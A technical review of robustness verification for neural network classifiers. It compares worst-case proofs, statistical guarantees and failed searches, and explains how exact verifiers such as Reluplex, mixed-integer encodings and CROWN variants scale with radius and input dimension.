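# Robustness verification around data points: how far exact proofs scale with input dimension, and what sampling offers instead

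## Robustness around a data point, and three kinds of guarantee

A neural network classifier takes a list of numbers and returns one score for each possible label. For an image, the numbers are brightness values; for an aircraft controller, they may be distances, angles and speeds. The network's answer is usually the label with the highest score. A network can be accurate on ordinary inputs and still fail on nearly identical ones, because a change too small for a person to notice can give a wrong label the highest score. Researchers call an input altered this way an adversarial example. Robustness verification is the attempt to show that, within stated limits, no such alteration exists, or at least that few do. Checking every altered input is infeasible, since Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, estimate that a single small image of a handwritten digit can have more than 10^200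 neighbours.

### The neighbourhood and the margin

The region of inputs that a claim covers is usually defined by distance. Given a data point x₀ with a known correct label y, the region contains every input within a distance ε of x₀. This region is called a neighbourhood of x₀, and ε is its radius.

Distance depends on the norm, the rule for measuring a change. The L1 norm adds up the changes to all the coordinates, the L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate. With two inputs, the three neighbourhoods are a diamond, a disc and a square (Li, Xie and Li 2020, *SoK*). With thousands of inputs, the norms can give very different sizes for the same change. For example, a small colour image has 3,072 values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If every value moves by 1/255 (one step of the usual brightness scale), the change measures about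 0.004 in L∞, 0.22 in L2 and 12 in L1. A radius is therefore meaningful only when its norm is given. Verifiers mostly work with L∞, which lets each value move by up to ε regardless of the others. One attraction of L∞, shared by L1, is that its limits are linear inequalities (Liu, Strong and colleagues 2020, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*).

Write f_i(x) for the score that the network gives to label i on input x. The margin is the score of the right label minus the best of the other scores:

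m(x) = f_y(x) − max f_i(x), with the maximum over all labels i other than y.

A positive margin means a right answer. Local robustness is then a single condition:

m(x) > 0 for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε.

An input in the region with m(x) ≤ 0 is a counterexample. Li and colleagues treat the condition as a minimisation problem. For each wrong label, they minimise the right label's lead over it across the region. If every minimum is positive, the network is robust there. With ten digits, this takes nine minimisations per image.

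*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) requires only that every input in the neighbourhood get the same label as the centre, so a network can count as robust around a point it misclassifies. The formula above rules this out because x₀ itself belongs to the region and must have a positive margin.

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its networks score five steering advisories and choose the one with the lowest score, so the sign of the margin flips. They found a counterexample at L∞ radius 0.05 around one of five arbitrary points and proved that none exists at 0.025. They proved robustness up to 0.1 around another point. Robustness in this sense is therefore a property of a network, a point and a radius together, and the same network may be much more robust at one point than at another.

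### Three statements that sound alike

A report that a network "passed" a robustness check around some point may mean any of the following.

1. No counterexample exists in the region.
2. An input drawn at random from the region violates the property with probability at most p, and the procedure behind this statement has a stated confidence, say 99%.
3. A search of the region found no counterexample.

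Call these a worst-case guarantee, a statistical guarantee and a failed search. They differ most plainly in what it would take to refute them.

A single counterexample refutes a worst-case guarantee. Anyone who has the network can check a proposed counterexample by confirming that it lies within the radius, running the network once to compute the scores, and checking the margin. This check is unreliable only when the margin is nearly zero, because computers round their arithmetic and the same input may fail on one machine and pass on another. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers of this yearly contest handle such cases. They rerun every counterexample in one fixed software environment. If it violates the property only when they allow the outputs an error of up to 10⁻⁴, the tool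 that submitted it keeps its points, but the counterexample does not overturn another tool's proof.

A statistical guarantee can hold even when there are many counterexamples, because it only bounds the violation probability, the chance that m(x) ≤ 0 when x is drawn from a stated distribution over the region. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) introduced this measure for neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, with uniform noise in a neighbourhood as one example of a distribution. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) adopts the margin-based definition, and *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) uses the complement, the probability that the prediction stays the same. Refuting a claim that the violation probability is at most p requires evidence that it exceeds p, such as a large fresh sample with far more failures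 than a probability of p would produce. That refutation also holds only at some confidence. The claim applies only to its stated distribution, and noise concentrated near the corners of the region may give a very different violation probability from uniform noise.

The confidence is a separate probability that describes the procedure. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) state the guarantee for their tool PROVERO in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*. The user sets a threshold θ for the share of failing inputs, a slack η and an error chance δ. If the true share is at most θ, the tool returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ; if the share exceeds θ + η, it returns "no" with at least that probability. There is no guarantee for shares between θ and θ + η. A single wrong "yes" is consistent with the guarantee, but a rate of wrong answers clearly above δ would violate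 it.

A failed search shows only that the search found no counterexample, so one may still exist. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks so that each would misclassify ten chosen inputs and behave well nearly everywhere else. They then attacked the regions around the data points with projected gradient descent, a standard search that repeatedly steps towards a lower margin, using 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps, and also with AutoAttack, a battery of different attacks. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples, even though the networks take only 10 to 75 input values, very few by the standards of image recognition. Because the networks were built to defeat the search, the miss rate is not an estimate for ordinary ones, but it shows that even a strong attack can miss counterexamples that exist.

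A worst-case guarantee implies that the violation probability is zero under every distribution on the region and that no search will ever find a violation. Neither a low violation probability nor a failed search implies a worst-case guarantee. Suppose a network fails throughout a box inside an L∞ neighbourhood, and the box is 90% as wide as the neighbourhood along every coordinate. With five inputs, the box fills 59% of the neighbourhood and a handful of random draws will hit it, but with 784 inputs it fills only about one part in 10^36.

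Baluta and colleagues illustrate two classifiers on which the measures disagree. One has its nearest counterexample further away, but a larger share of the inputs within the radius fail. They also raise the objection that this share is irrelevant when an attacker can choose the input, because the attacker will choose the worst one. Webb and colleagues in effect answer that most applications tolerate some risk and that perfect robustness is rarely attainable. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) assigns worst-case measures to security and proportions to reliability in benign surroundings. That seems right as long as the chosen distribution resembles the disturbances that really occur, which uniform noise over a box seldom does. Mu and Lim add that a probability about a probability, with a tolerance and a significance level to justify, is hard to interpret and harder to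 compare.

The word "probabilistic" can be confusing here. Li and colleagues apply it to a verification method that has a small chance of certifying a point that is not robust, but such a method still certifies the absence of any counterexample. Randomised smoothing, which replaces a classifier with the majority vote of its answers under random noise, is one such method. Zhao therefore counts it among the worst-case methods, although it works by sampling.

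### Verifiers and their verdicts

A verifier receives a network, a region and a property, and returns one of three verdicts: proved, refuted or unknown. A refutation normally comes with a counterexample. In the competition, "unsat" means proved and "sat" means refuted, because each question is a request for a counterexample. A correct "sat" or "unsat" earns ten points, an unknown or a timeout earns none, and a wrong verdict loses 150.

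The penalty reflects the value of soundness. A verifier is sound if it never declares a property proved when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question correctly. Exact verification uses a method that is both sound and complete. Most sound but incomplete methods compute bounds that contain every score the network could produce over the region. If the correct label stays ahead even for the worst scores within those bounds, the property holds. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, since the network may never produce those scores. Complete methods analyze the inconclusive questions further, typically by splitting them into cases.

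The condition "given enough time" matters in practice because every run has a time limit and, as Katz and colleagues proved, deciding such properties is NP-complete for networks with the common ReLU activation. A complete verifier therefore returns "unknown" quite often, and that verdict is not evidence against the network.

Soundness can also be lost in implementation. Zhou and colleagues used their planted counterexamples to catch false proofs from three well-known verifiers, two of which shared a bug in how they handled one type of layer. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their floating-point implementation did not strictly guarantee soundness. SobolBox, a 2026 competition entrant, uses a method that is itself unsound. It samples the region, pushes the sampled outputs towards their extremes and, if it finds no violation, returns "unsat", the verdict for a proof. In the competition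 report by Ladner and colleagues, its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound.

Searches and sound verifiers work well together. The distance to the nearest counterexample is usually unknown, but any counterexample gives an upper limit on it and any proof gives a lower limit. For the earlier ACAS Xu point, the two methods together place this distance between 0.025 and 0.05. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) sorts the field along these lines, with formal verification for lower limits, adversarial testing for upper limits, and statistical verification for the violation probability.

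### Input dimension, network size and radius

The input dimension is the number of values a network takes as input. Four examples show its scale. The parameter counts are for competition networks that Ladner and colleagues list.

| Task | Input dimension | Network parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu aircraft controller | 5 | 13,000 |
| MNIST handwritten digits, 28 by 28, grey | 784 | 575,000 |
| CIFAR images, 32 by 32, colour | 3,072 | 68,000 to 3.8 million |
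| ImageNet photographs, 224 by 224, colour | 150,528 | 138 million |

Input dimension and network size need not grow together, although the order of the table suggests that they do. Parameter counts within the CIFAR row differ by a factor of more than fifty, and the same competition includes networks with 2 inputs and up to 67 million parameters (many of them zeros). The input dimension also doesn't determine how many values are free to vary. The questions about the ImageNet network range from changes to a single pixel to changes to the entire image. The effective input dimension is the number of values that may vary independently within the region, so a proof about one pixel of a photograph has a low effective dimension even though the network is large.

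The radius matters just as much. For the same ACAS Xu network and point, Katz and colleagues needed 6 seconds for a proof at radius 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at radius 0.1. Yet a larger radius does not always go with harder questions, because researchers often train a separate network for each radius. Ladner and colleagues give results for CIFAR-10 networks trained to be easy to verify, with 10,000 questions per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. At radius 2/255, the verifier ran out of time on 658 questions for one architecture and 1,433 for a wider version of it. At 8/255, the counts were 134 and 132, but the networks trained for that radius were less accurate, at about 57% on unaltered images compared with 84% for the other two. All four networks take in 3,072 values, so a claim that a method "scales to CIFAR" leaves out the differences in radius, training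 and architecture behind these counts.

### Beyond the chosen regions

A proof covers only the region in its statement. An L∞ neighbourhood of radius 0.1 around an MNIST image takes up at most 0.2^784, or about 10^−548, of the space of possible images, and proofs around all 10,000 test images would together cover at most 10^−544. These fractions exaggerate the problem, because nearly all of that space is noise that nobody will feed to the network. But a newly written digit will almost always differ from every test image by more than 0.1 in some pixel, so none of the proofs will apply to it.

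Katz and colleagues encoded two copies of a network side by side to check whether any two nearby inputs, anywhere in the input space, could receive very different scores, but they succeeded only on small networks. One family of competition benchmarks includes safety properties that cover a controller's whole bounded state space, but that space has only two to six dimensions. For images, the usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that have a proof of robustness around them. The CIFAR-10 network with 658 timeouts reached 66%. Each proof covers only the neighborhood of one image. Expecting about 66% of future images to have such a proof is an inference from a sample, and it holds only if those images come from the same source as the test set.

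## How exact verification decides a region

Most networks that exact verifiers handle have one kind of nonlinear unit, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which takes a weighted sum z and outputs max(0, z). If z is positive, the unit is active and outputs z; otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. Both rules are linear, and so are the weighted sums that make up the rest of the network. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the whole network is therefore a single linear function, and finding its lowest margin is easy. Verification is hard because the pattern can change from one input to the next.

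### Linear pieces and unstable units

Here is a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs and two ReLUs, A and B:

m(x) = 1 − A − B, with A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and B = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The L∞ neighbourhood of radius r around (0, 0) is a square in which both inputs range from −r to r. Unit A switches on or off along one diagonal and unit B along the other, so the diagonals cut the square into four triangles. In the right triangle both units are active and the margin is 1 − 2x₁. In the left triangle both are inactive and the margin is 1. In the top triangle only A is active and the margin is 1 − x₁ − x₂. In the bottom triangle only B is active and the margin is 1 − x₁ + x₂. The lowest margin in the square is 1 − 2r, along its right edge. The network is therefore robust around (0, 0) for every radius below 0.5.

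A ReLU is unstable if its input can be positive or negative within the region, as with A and B here. If its input keeps one sign throughout, the unit is stable, and a verifier can replace it with z or zero. Each unstable unit has two possible states, so k of them allow up to 2^k patterns. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) points out that stabilising ten units therefore divides the worst-case number of patterns by 1,024.

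2^k is an upper limit, often far above the actual number. Ten lines cut a plane into at most 56 pieces, so ten ReLUs in one layer fed by two inputs can have at most 56 patterns, far fewer than 1,024. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) state in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that the number of linear pieces grows no faster than n^(hd) for a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n units each. That is still far too many to list for an image classifier.

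### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues proved their NP-completeness result by turning a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, gives a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r" and asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. For each clause they build units that compute

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which is 1 if at least one of the three terms is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. A last unit adds up the clauses. With n clauses, some input makes the output n exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle. Few computer scientists believe that such an algorithm exists.

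The original proof had gaps. A network's inputs vary continuously, so the construction needs extra units that rule out everything between "false" (0) and "true" (1). In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) showed that the units meant to do this let every value through, and replaced them with units that work. They also repaired the argument that the problem is no harder than NP. Their certificate for a counterexample is the pattern of active and inactive units. Given this pattern, the problem becomes a linear program (optimising a linear function under linear inequalities), which computers can solve efficiently. Verification therefore takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, but it remains NP-hard for networks with a single layer.

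The theorem means that, unless P = NP, no exact verifier is fast on every network. It doesn't establish how often slow cases arise. Its proof uses networks built to encode logic puzzles, with inputs that range over the whole interval from 0 to 1, whereas a typical robustness question concerns a trained network and a small neighbourhood of a data point.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that the networks that are hard to verify exactly do not all depend on precisely chosen weights. Even when random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ shifts every weight, no exact verifier has a polynomial expected running time for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently. The proof uses logical formulas in which either all clauses can hold or at least a tenth must fail. The resulting difference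 in the network's output grows in proportion to the number of clauses, and the accumulated noise is too small to hide it. Soltanalian notes that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify; the evidence for those is measured running times.

A counterexample is short and quick to check, but nobody knows a kind of proof that is always comparably short when no counterexample exists. A proof may therefore have to be a long list of cases, each with its own bound.

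### From intervals to cases

An exact verifier is designed to avoid checking most of those cases. It starts with the form of bound propagation that needs the least computation, which calculates an interval for every value in the network. In the example, the inputs to A and B both lie between −2r and 2r, so each output lies between 0 and 2r and the margin is at least 1 − 4r. This bound is sound but loose, because it is calculated as if A and B could both reach 2r at the same point, although A reaches 2r only at x₂ = r and B only at x₂ = −r.

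Linear relaxation keeps track of how values depend on the inputs. Suppose an unstable ReLU has input z between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. Its output y satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

On a graph, these inequalities enclose the bent line of the ReLU in a triangle, hence the name triangle relaxation. With l = −2r and u = 2r, the upper edge is y ≤ z/2 + r. Putting this into the margin for both units gives

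m(x) ≥ 1 − (x₁ + x₂)/2 − r − (x₁ − x₂)/2 − r = 1 − 2r − x₁ ≥ 1 − 3r.

The x₂ terms cancel, which cannot happen with intervals because they contain no x₂ to cancel.

At r = 0.4 the true minimum is 0.2, the interval bound is −0.6 and the relaxed bound is −0.2. The network is robust, but neither bound proves it, so the verifier has to split.

Branch and bound picks an unstable ReLU, treats its active and inactive states as separate cases, and computes a new bound for each. A case with a positive bound is finished. The algorithm splits the others on another unit. The example takes two splits.

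| Case | Margin within the case | Lower bound at r = 0.4 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 1 − A − B | −0.2 | split on A |
| A inactive | 1 − B | 0.2 | proved |
| A active | 1 − x₁ − x₂ − B | −0.2 | split on B |
| A active, B inactive | 1 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.2 | proved |
| A active, B active | 1 − 2x₁ | 0.2 | proved |

Three final cases cover the square, instead of one for each of the four possible patterns, because the bound for "A inactive" was good enough without a decision about B. In larger networks, this kind of saving lets proofs finish in hours that would otherwise never finish. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs, so 2³⁰⁰ patterns are conceivable, but Katz and colleagues found that tighter bounds often settled the state of all the remaining units after splits on about 10% of them. In their tests of ten safety properties, the deepest chain of nested splits averaged at most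 69 units.

The procedure is sound because every bound is, and complete because the splits eventually run out. Once every unstable unit has a fixed state, no relaxation remains and an exact linear calculation decides the case. (A verifier can also cut the region itself into smaller boxes, which suits networks with few inputs.)

### Reluplex, integer programming and CROWN

Exact verifiers share this outline but differ in when they split and how they compute bounds. Reluplex, the verifier of Katz and colleagues, delays splitting. It extends the simplex method for linear programs by storing each ReLU as a pair of variables, one for the input and one for the output, and temporarily allowing the two to mismatch. It looks for an assignment that violates the property, then repairs the mismatches one at a time. In the example at r = 0.4, it might set A to 0.8 and B to 0.2, so that the margin is zero.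 But A = 0.8 forces x₁ = x₂ = 0.4, which makes the input of B zero, in conflict with its output of 0.2. Repairing one pair may break another. Reluplex splits on a unit only after repairing it five times, and many units never need that many repairs.

The delay helped at the time. Reluplex answered eight simple questions about ACAS Xu networks, all of which had a satisfying input, in 93 seconds or less each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three within about a second and reached its four-hour limit on the other five. According to its logs, those five were the ones where it couldn't avoid splitting.

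A better encoding changed that picture. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each unstable ReLU a switch a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, and y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 0 forces y = 0, and a = 1 forces y = z. The solver first lets a take any value between 0 and 1, which reproduces the triangle relaxation, and then branches on a = 0 and a = 1. Stable units need no switch, so tighter values of l and u can reduce the number of switches. The verifier computes intervals first and solves linear programs only for units whose sign the intervals don't determine. On one MNIST network, it took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. Replacing l and u with a single symmetric limit, as several earlier encodings had done, raised the average to 4,598 seconds. In a separate comparison on small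 MNIST networks, the full method was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex.

Linear programs give good bounds, but they are slow and hard to run on graphics processors (GPUs). CROWN, a bound-propagation method, avoids them. It keeps one line above and one line below each unstable ReLU and substitutes them backwards, layer by layer, until the margin has a lower bound that is linear in the inputs. The calculation of 1 − 3r above is a small instance. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle. The lower line is y ≥ αz, with any slope α from 0 to 1, and a refinement called α-CROWN adjusts these slopes to raise the final bound. Every slope in that range is sound, so the adjustment can stop at any time. (It makes no difference in the example, where the margin subtracts both ReLUs and only the upper lines count.)

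Plain CROWN has a weakness inside branch and bound. In the case "A inactive" it can set A to zero, but it cannot use the fact that x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 anywhere else. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, add such facts to the bound with multipliers. Suppose another unit takes x₁ as its input, and consider the case where A and B are both inactive. The box alone allows x₁ to be as large as r. But x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are now both at most zero, so for any non-negative β₁ and β₂,

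x₁ ≤ x₁ − β₁(x₁ + x₂) − β₂(x₁ − x₂).

With both multipliers at ½, the right-hand side is zero, so the extra unit is inactive throughout the case and the verifier never has to split on it. β-CROWN finds good multipliers by gradient ascent. It can also use the multipliers to detect cases whose assumptions contradict one another and so contain no inputs. Plain CROWN cannot detect these cases, so splitting alone does not make it complete.

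The gain comes from spending less time on each branch. Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on three CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 questions for each network and a limit of one hour per question. On the network called Base, an older branch-and-bound verifier that relied on linear programs examined about 1,000 branches per question, took 2,368 seconds on average and timed out on 36% of the questions. β-CROWN examined about 208,000 branches per question, took 118 seconds on average and timed out on 3%. The older verifier therefore spent more than two seconds per branch, compared with less than a thousandth of a second for β-CROWN. The comparison is rough because the older verifier's figures come from other researchers' reports, but different hardware can hardly explain a factor of several thousand.

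The choice of unit to split on also affects the number of branches and the running time. With a simpler rule, β-CROWN needed about 510,000 branches and 226 seconds on the same questions. The better rule tests a few promising candidates with quick bounds before choosing one.

These methods have since been combined. The developers of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, explain in the report by Ladner and colleagues that it combines GPU bound propagation with branch and bound and, for smaller networks, uses the mixed-integer encoding with bounds from α-CROWN.

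### Why the radius matters so much

In the two-input example, the radius alone determines how much work a proof takes. Intervals suffice below a radius of 0.25, and the triangle relaxation suffices below one third. From there up to 0.5, a verifier with these bounds has to split, and at 0.5 the first counterexamples appear. As a region grows, more units become unstable, and the triangle around each unstable unit gets bigger.

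Whether the proof needs a split also depends on where the square is centred. If the centre moves to (1, 0) and r stays below 0.5, the inputs to A and B are at least 1 − 2r, which is positive. Both units are therefore active everywhere, and the margin is exactly 1 − 2x₁, which is negative throughout the square. If the network has two labels and the other one is correct here, the margin changes sign and becomes 2x₁ − 1, with a minimum of 1 − 2r. At r = 0.4 that minimum is 0.2, the same as around (0, 0), but the proof needs no split. It still needs linear bounds, because intervals again give −0.6.

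*Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (2022) traces how the number of unstable ReLUs in a small network grows with the region. At radius zero, the region is a single input and every ReLU is stable. As the region grows, the number rises by one each time another unit's range begins to include zero. In large networks, these increases follow one another quickly.

Running times show the combined result. Katz and colleagues proved robustness around these two ACAS Xu points at all five radii they tried.

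| L∞ radius | Point 3 | Point 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 s | 6 s |
| 0.025 | 53 s | 221 s |
| 0.05 | 99 s | 1,331 s |
| 0.075 | 436 s | 4,344 s |
| 0.1 | 863 s | 14,560 s |

Doubling the radius from 0.05 to 0.1 multiplied the verification time by about 9 at one point and 11 at the other. Two points and one early verifier are not enough to fit a scaling law, but the time clearly grows much faster than in proportion to the radius. The times for the two points also differ by a factor of 17 at the largest radius, with the same network and verifier.

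To test how much a small region helps, Tjeng and colleagues computed the limits l and u as if the input could be any image, and imposed the neighbourhood only afterwards. The answers stayed correct, but many units that are stable within the neighbourhood had to be treated as unstable. The average search grew from about 2 cases to 650, and the time per image from 3.5 to 58 seconds.

Their measurements also show that the total number of ReLUs is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. All the networks below classify MNIST digits, with an L∞ radius of 0.1. Adversarial training uses inputs that an attack has altered. Certified training minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case error. For these networks, that bound came from a linear or a semidefinite relaxation.

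| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable (mean) | Wrong labels ruled out early (mean, of 9) | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified (linear) | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s |
| Large convolutional, certified (linear) | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s |
| Two-layer, adversarial | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 s |
| One-layer, certified (semidefinite) | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s |

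Verifying the network with 48,064 ReLUs takes about a seventh as long as verifying the one-layer network with 500, although the two have similar numbers of unstable units. This is probably partly because bounds alone rule out about seven of the nine wrong labels for the larger network before the search starts, and none for the smaller one (fourth column). The slowest network in the table has fewer unstable units than two of the faster ones, so the number of unstable units alone doesn't predict the time.

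### The limit on single-neuron relaxations

Tightening the relaxation reduces the need for splitting, which takes a lot of computation, but Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) found a limit to this approach in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. Many fast verifiers, including CROWN, relax each ReLU separately, using only the range of its input. The triangle is the tightest convex shape this allows, so no such method can give tighter bounds than a verifier that uses the full triangle for every unit and solves the resulting linear programs exactly. Salman and colleagues ran that verifier, using more than 22 years of processor time.

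The ideal relaxation was only slightly better than methods that need less computation. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the radius at which an attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the radius that the ideal relaxation could prove. On one adversarially trained network at radius 0.1, the attack succeeded on 16% of the test images, while the relaxation failed to prove robustness for 62%. A mixed-integer verifier with a one-hour limit failed to prove it for 34%. The two-input example has a similar gap, since its relaxation proves robustness only up to a radius of one third, while the nearest counterexample is at one half, 1.5 times as far.

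The barrier applies only to methods that fit its description, and there are several ways around it. One is to constrain ReLUs jointly. In the example, A + B ≤ 2r everywhere in the square. Adding this inequality raises the bound from 1 − 3r to 1 − 2r, the true minimum, and proves robustness at r = 0.4 without any split. Multi-neuron methods search for such inequalities over small groups of units. Cutting planes, which serve the same purpose, are extra inequalities that every real input satisfies but that exclude some of the impossible combinations a relaxation allows. α,β-CROWN now generates them during its search, using methods called GCP-CROWN and BICCOS.

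A tighter relaxation is possible even one neuron at a time. The triangle uses the range of the sum x₁ + x₂ but ignores the separate ranges of x₁ and x₂, and Tjeng and colleagues had already noted that those ranges justify further constraints. In the example, A is at most r + x₂ and B is at most r − x₂. Adding the two gives A + B ≤ 2r again. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops a stronger single-neuron relaxation, and its fast propagation algorithm outperforms the best possible verifier subject to the barrier.

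Semidefinite relaxations, which optimise over matrices and so can capture how units vary together, are usually tighter still, but they are slow. Wang and colleagues report that one such verifier takes two to three hours on a GPU for a single property. Because any one sound proof is enough, *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026) runs a faster linear method first and a semidefinite one only on the images that remain unproven. On an MNIST network, this cut the total time from 156 to 72 minutes. It also raised the share of images with a proof from 22% to 36%, because the semidefinite solver had failed to finish on some images that the linear method could prove.

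So far, fast splitting has done at least as well as elaborate relaxation. On a small convolutional MNIST network, Wang and colleagues list proofs for 15.8% of images with CROWN alone, 59.8% with the multi-neuron method PRIMA, and 72.7% with β-CROWN and splitting. An attack showed that no verifier could exceed 73.2%. β-CROWN was also faster, taking 7 seconds per image to PRIMA's 42.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

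The other way to reduce the work is to change the network. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) treats the number of units a verifier must branch on as the main bottleneck and trains explicitly for stability. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) pursues the same aim by training neurons to behave consistently. Its networks have more stable units, and the share of questions proved stays high as the radius grows. With other training methods, the share falls sharply.

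Certified training has a similar effect even when stability is not its stated goal. In the table above, the two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but the certified one has less than a quarter as many unstable units and takes about a fortieth of the time to verify. It is also less accurate. Tjeng and colleagues report that it misclassifies 1.89% of unaltered digits, compared with 0.96% for the adversarially trained network. Verification shows that the certified network fails somewhere in the neighbourhood for exactly 4.38% of test images. For the other network, timeouts leave this figure anywhere between 4.21% and 7.21%, so the results don't establish which of the two is more robust.

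Among four certified networks of this architecture, those trained for larger radii were less accurate but took no longer to verify. Tjeng and colleagues trained each network for a different radius, from 0.1 to 0.4. Verification took between 3.5 and 7.3 seconds per image, with no upward trend, while the error on unaltered digits rose with the radius, from 1.9% to 4.2%, 11.4% and 26.1%.

The same early kind of certified training lowered accuracy far more on colour images. Tjeng and colleagues verified two CIFAR-10 networks. The one tested at radius 2/255 classified about 61% of unaltered images correctly, and a larger one tested at 8/255 only about 27%, whereas ordinary training reaches well over 90%. Part of that loss comes from robustness itself, which tends to reduce accuracy in adversarially trained networks too. Maleki and colleagues warn that a network trained against one kind of bound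 may do poorly when a verifier uses another, so a low certified accuracy can result from a mismatch between training and verifier as well as from a real lack of robustness.

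## What a larger input dimension changes

An ImageNet photograph has 192 times as many input values as an MNIST digit. Three things usually change with the larger input: the same L∞ radius permits a larger total change, the region has more coordinates to split, and the network is bigger. The first two effects depend on how many values are free to vary, which may be only a few even in a large image.

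### The same radius, a larger change

At a corner of an L∞ neighbourhood, every input has moved by the full radius r, so with d inputs the corner is at L2 distance r√d from the centre. The table gives this distance for a radius of 8/255, along with a toy estimate of its effect on a network's first layer.

| Input dimension | L2 distance to a corner | Unstable first-layer units (toy model) |
|---|---|---|
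| 5 | 0.07 | 6% |
| 784 | 0.88 | 62% |
| 3,072 | 1.74 | 92% |
| 150,528 | 12.2 | nearly all |

Within the neighbourhood, the weighted sum that enters a first-layer ReLU can rise or fall by up to r times the total of the absolute weights, because all the inputs can change in the directions that push the sum the same way. Random noise moves the sum far less because it mostly cancels out. The toy model gives every weight the size 1/√d, which keeps the typical size of the sum the same for every d, so the sum can rise or fall by up to r√d. The last column gives the chance that the sum at the centre lies within r√d of zero, assuming it varies from unit to unit like a standard normal variable.

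The ranges can be much narrower in real networks. A convolutional unit that reads a 3 by 3 patch of a colour image has 27 inputs whatever the size of the image, so under the same assumptions its sum moves by only 0.16. But deeper units depend on more of the image, and the ranges can grow again.

A larger dimension also makes interval bounds looser, because they are calculated as if all units could reach their limits at the same point, as with A and B in the earlier example. If two units have weights with independent random signs, the corner that raises the first sum by r√d typically changes the second by only about r. This change is 45% of the second sum's maximum with five inputs and less than 2% with 3,072. Linear relaxation accounts for some of this cancellation, but its triangles also grow with the range of each unit's input.

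### Splitting inputs and splitting ReLUs

Halving the range of each of d inputs produces 2^d boxes. That is 32 boxes for ACAS Xu, about 10^236 for an MNIST digit and about 10^925 for a CIFAR image, and each box still has half the original radius.

A verifier need not split every input, but splitting one input achieves little when there are many. With d inputs and weights of equal size, halving the range of one input narrows the range of a weighted sum by a fraction 1/(2d), which is 10% for five inputs and 0.016% for 3,072. Fixing a ReLU as active or inactive removes all the slack at that unit, whatever the input dimension. But in a low-dimensional region, a few rounds of input splitting can make the boxes so small that most ReLUs become stable, however many there are.

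Ladner and colleagues report that PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, splits inputs on smaller problems and ReLUs on larger networks. CORA, another entrant, splits both. Input dimension also limits the sampling tool SobolBox, which returns "unknown" above 21,201 effective input dimensions because the sequence that generates its sample points supports no more.

How a larger input affects network size depends on the architecture. One family of networks in the competition uses the same seven hidden layers of 250 ReLUs for digits and for colour images. Going from 784 to 3,072 inputs raises the number of parameters from about 575,000 to 1.1 million, all in the first layer. Each bound takes more arithmetic, but there are still 1,750 ReLUs and at most 2^1750 activation patterns. In a convolutional network, the number of ReLUs can grow while the number of filter weights stays the same,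 because the same filters slide over a larger image.

### Samples that add up to a proof

Samples can prove robustness if there is a known limit on how fast the margin changes between them. The margin is Lipschitz with constant L if

|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′ in the region.

A sample with margin s then rules out counterexamples closer to it than s/L. If such neighbourhoods cover the whole region, the network is robust there.

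In the two-input network from the previous section, m(x) = 1 − A − B, the margin changes by at most twice the L∞ distance on each linear piece, so L = 2. With this L, one sample at the centre, where the margin is 1, is enough to prove that the margin is at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 everywhere within r = 0.4. This bound equals the exact minimum. But finding this L required listing the linear pieces, and a large network has far too many for that.

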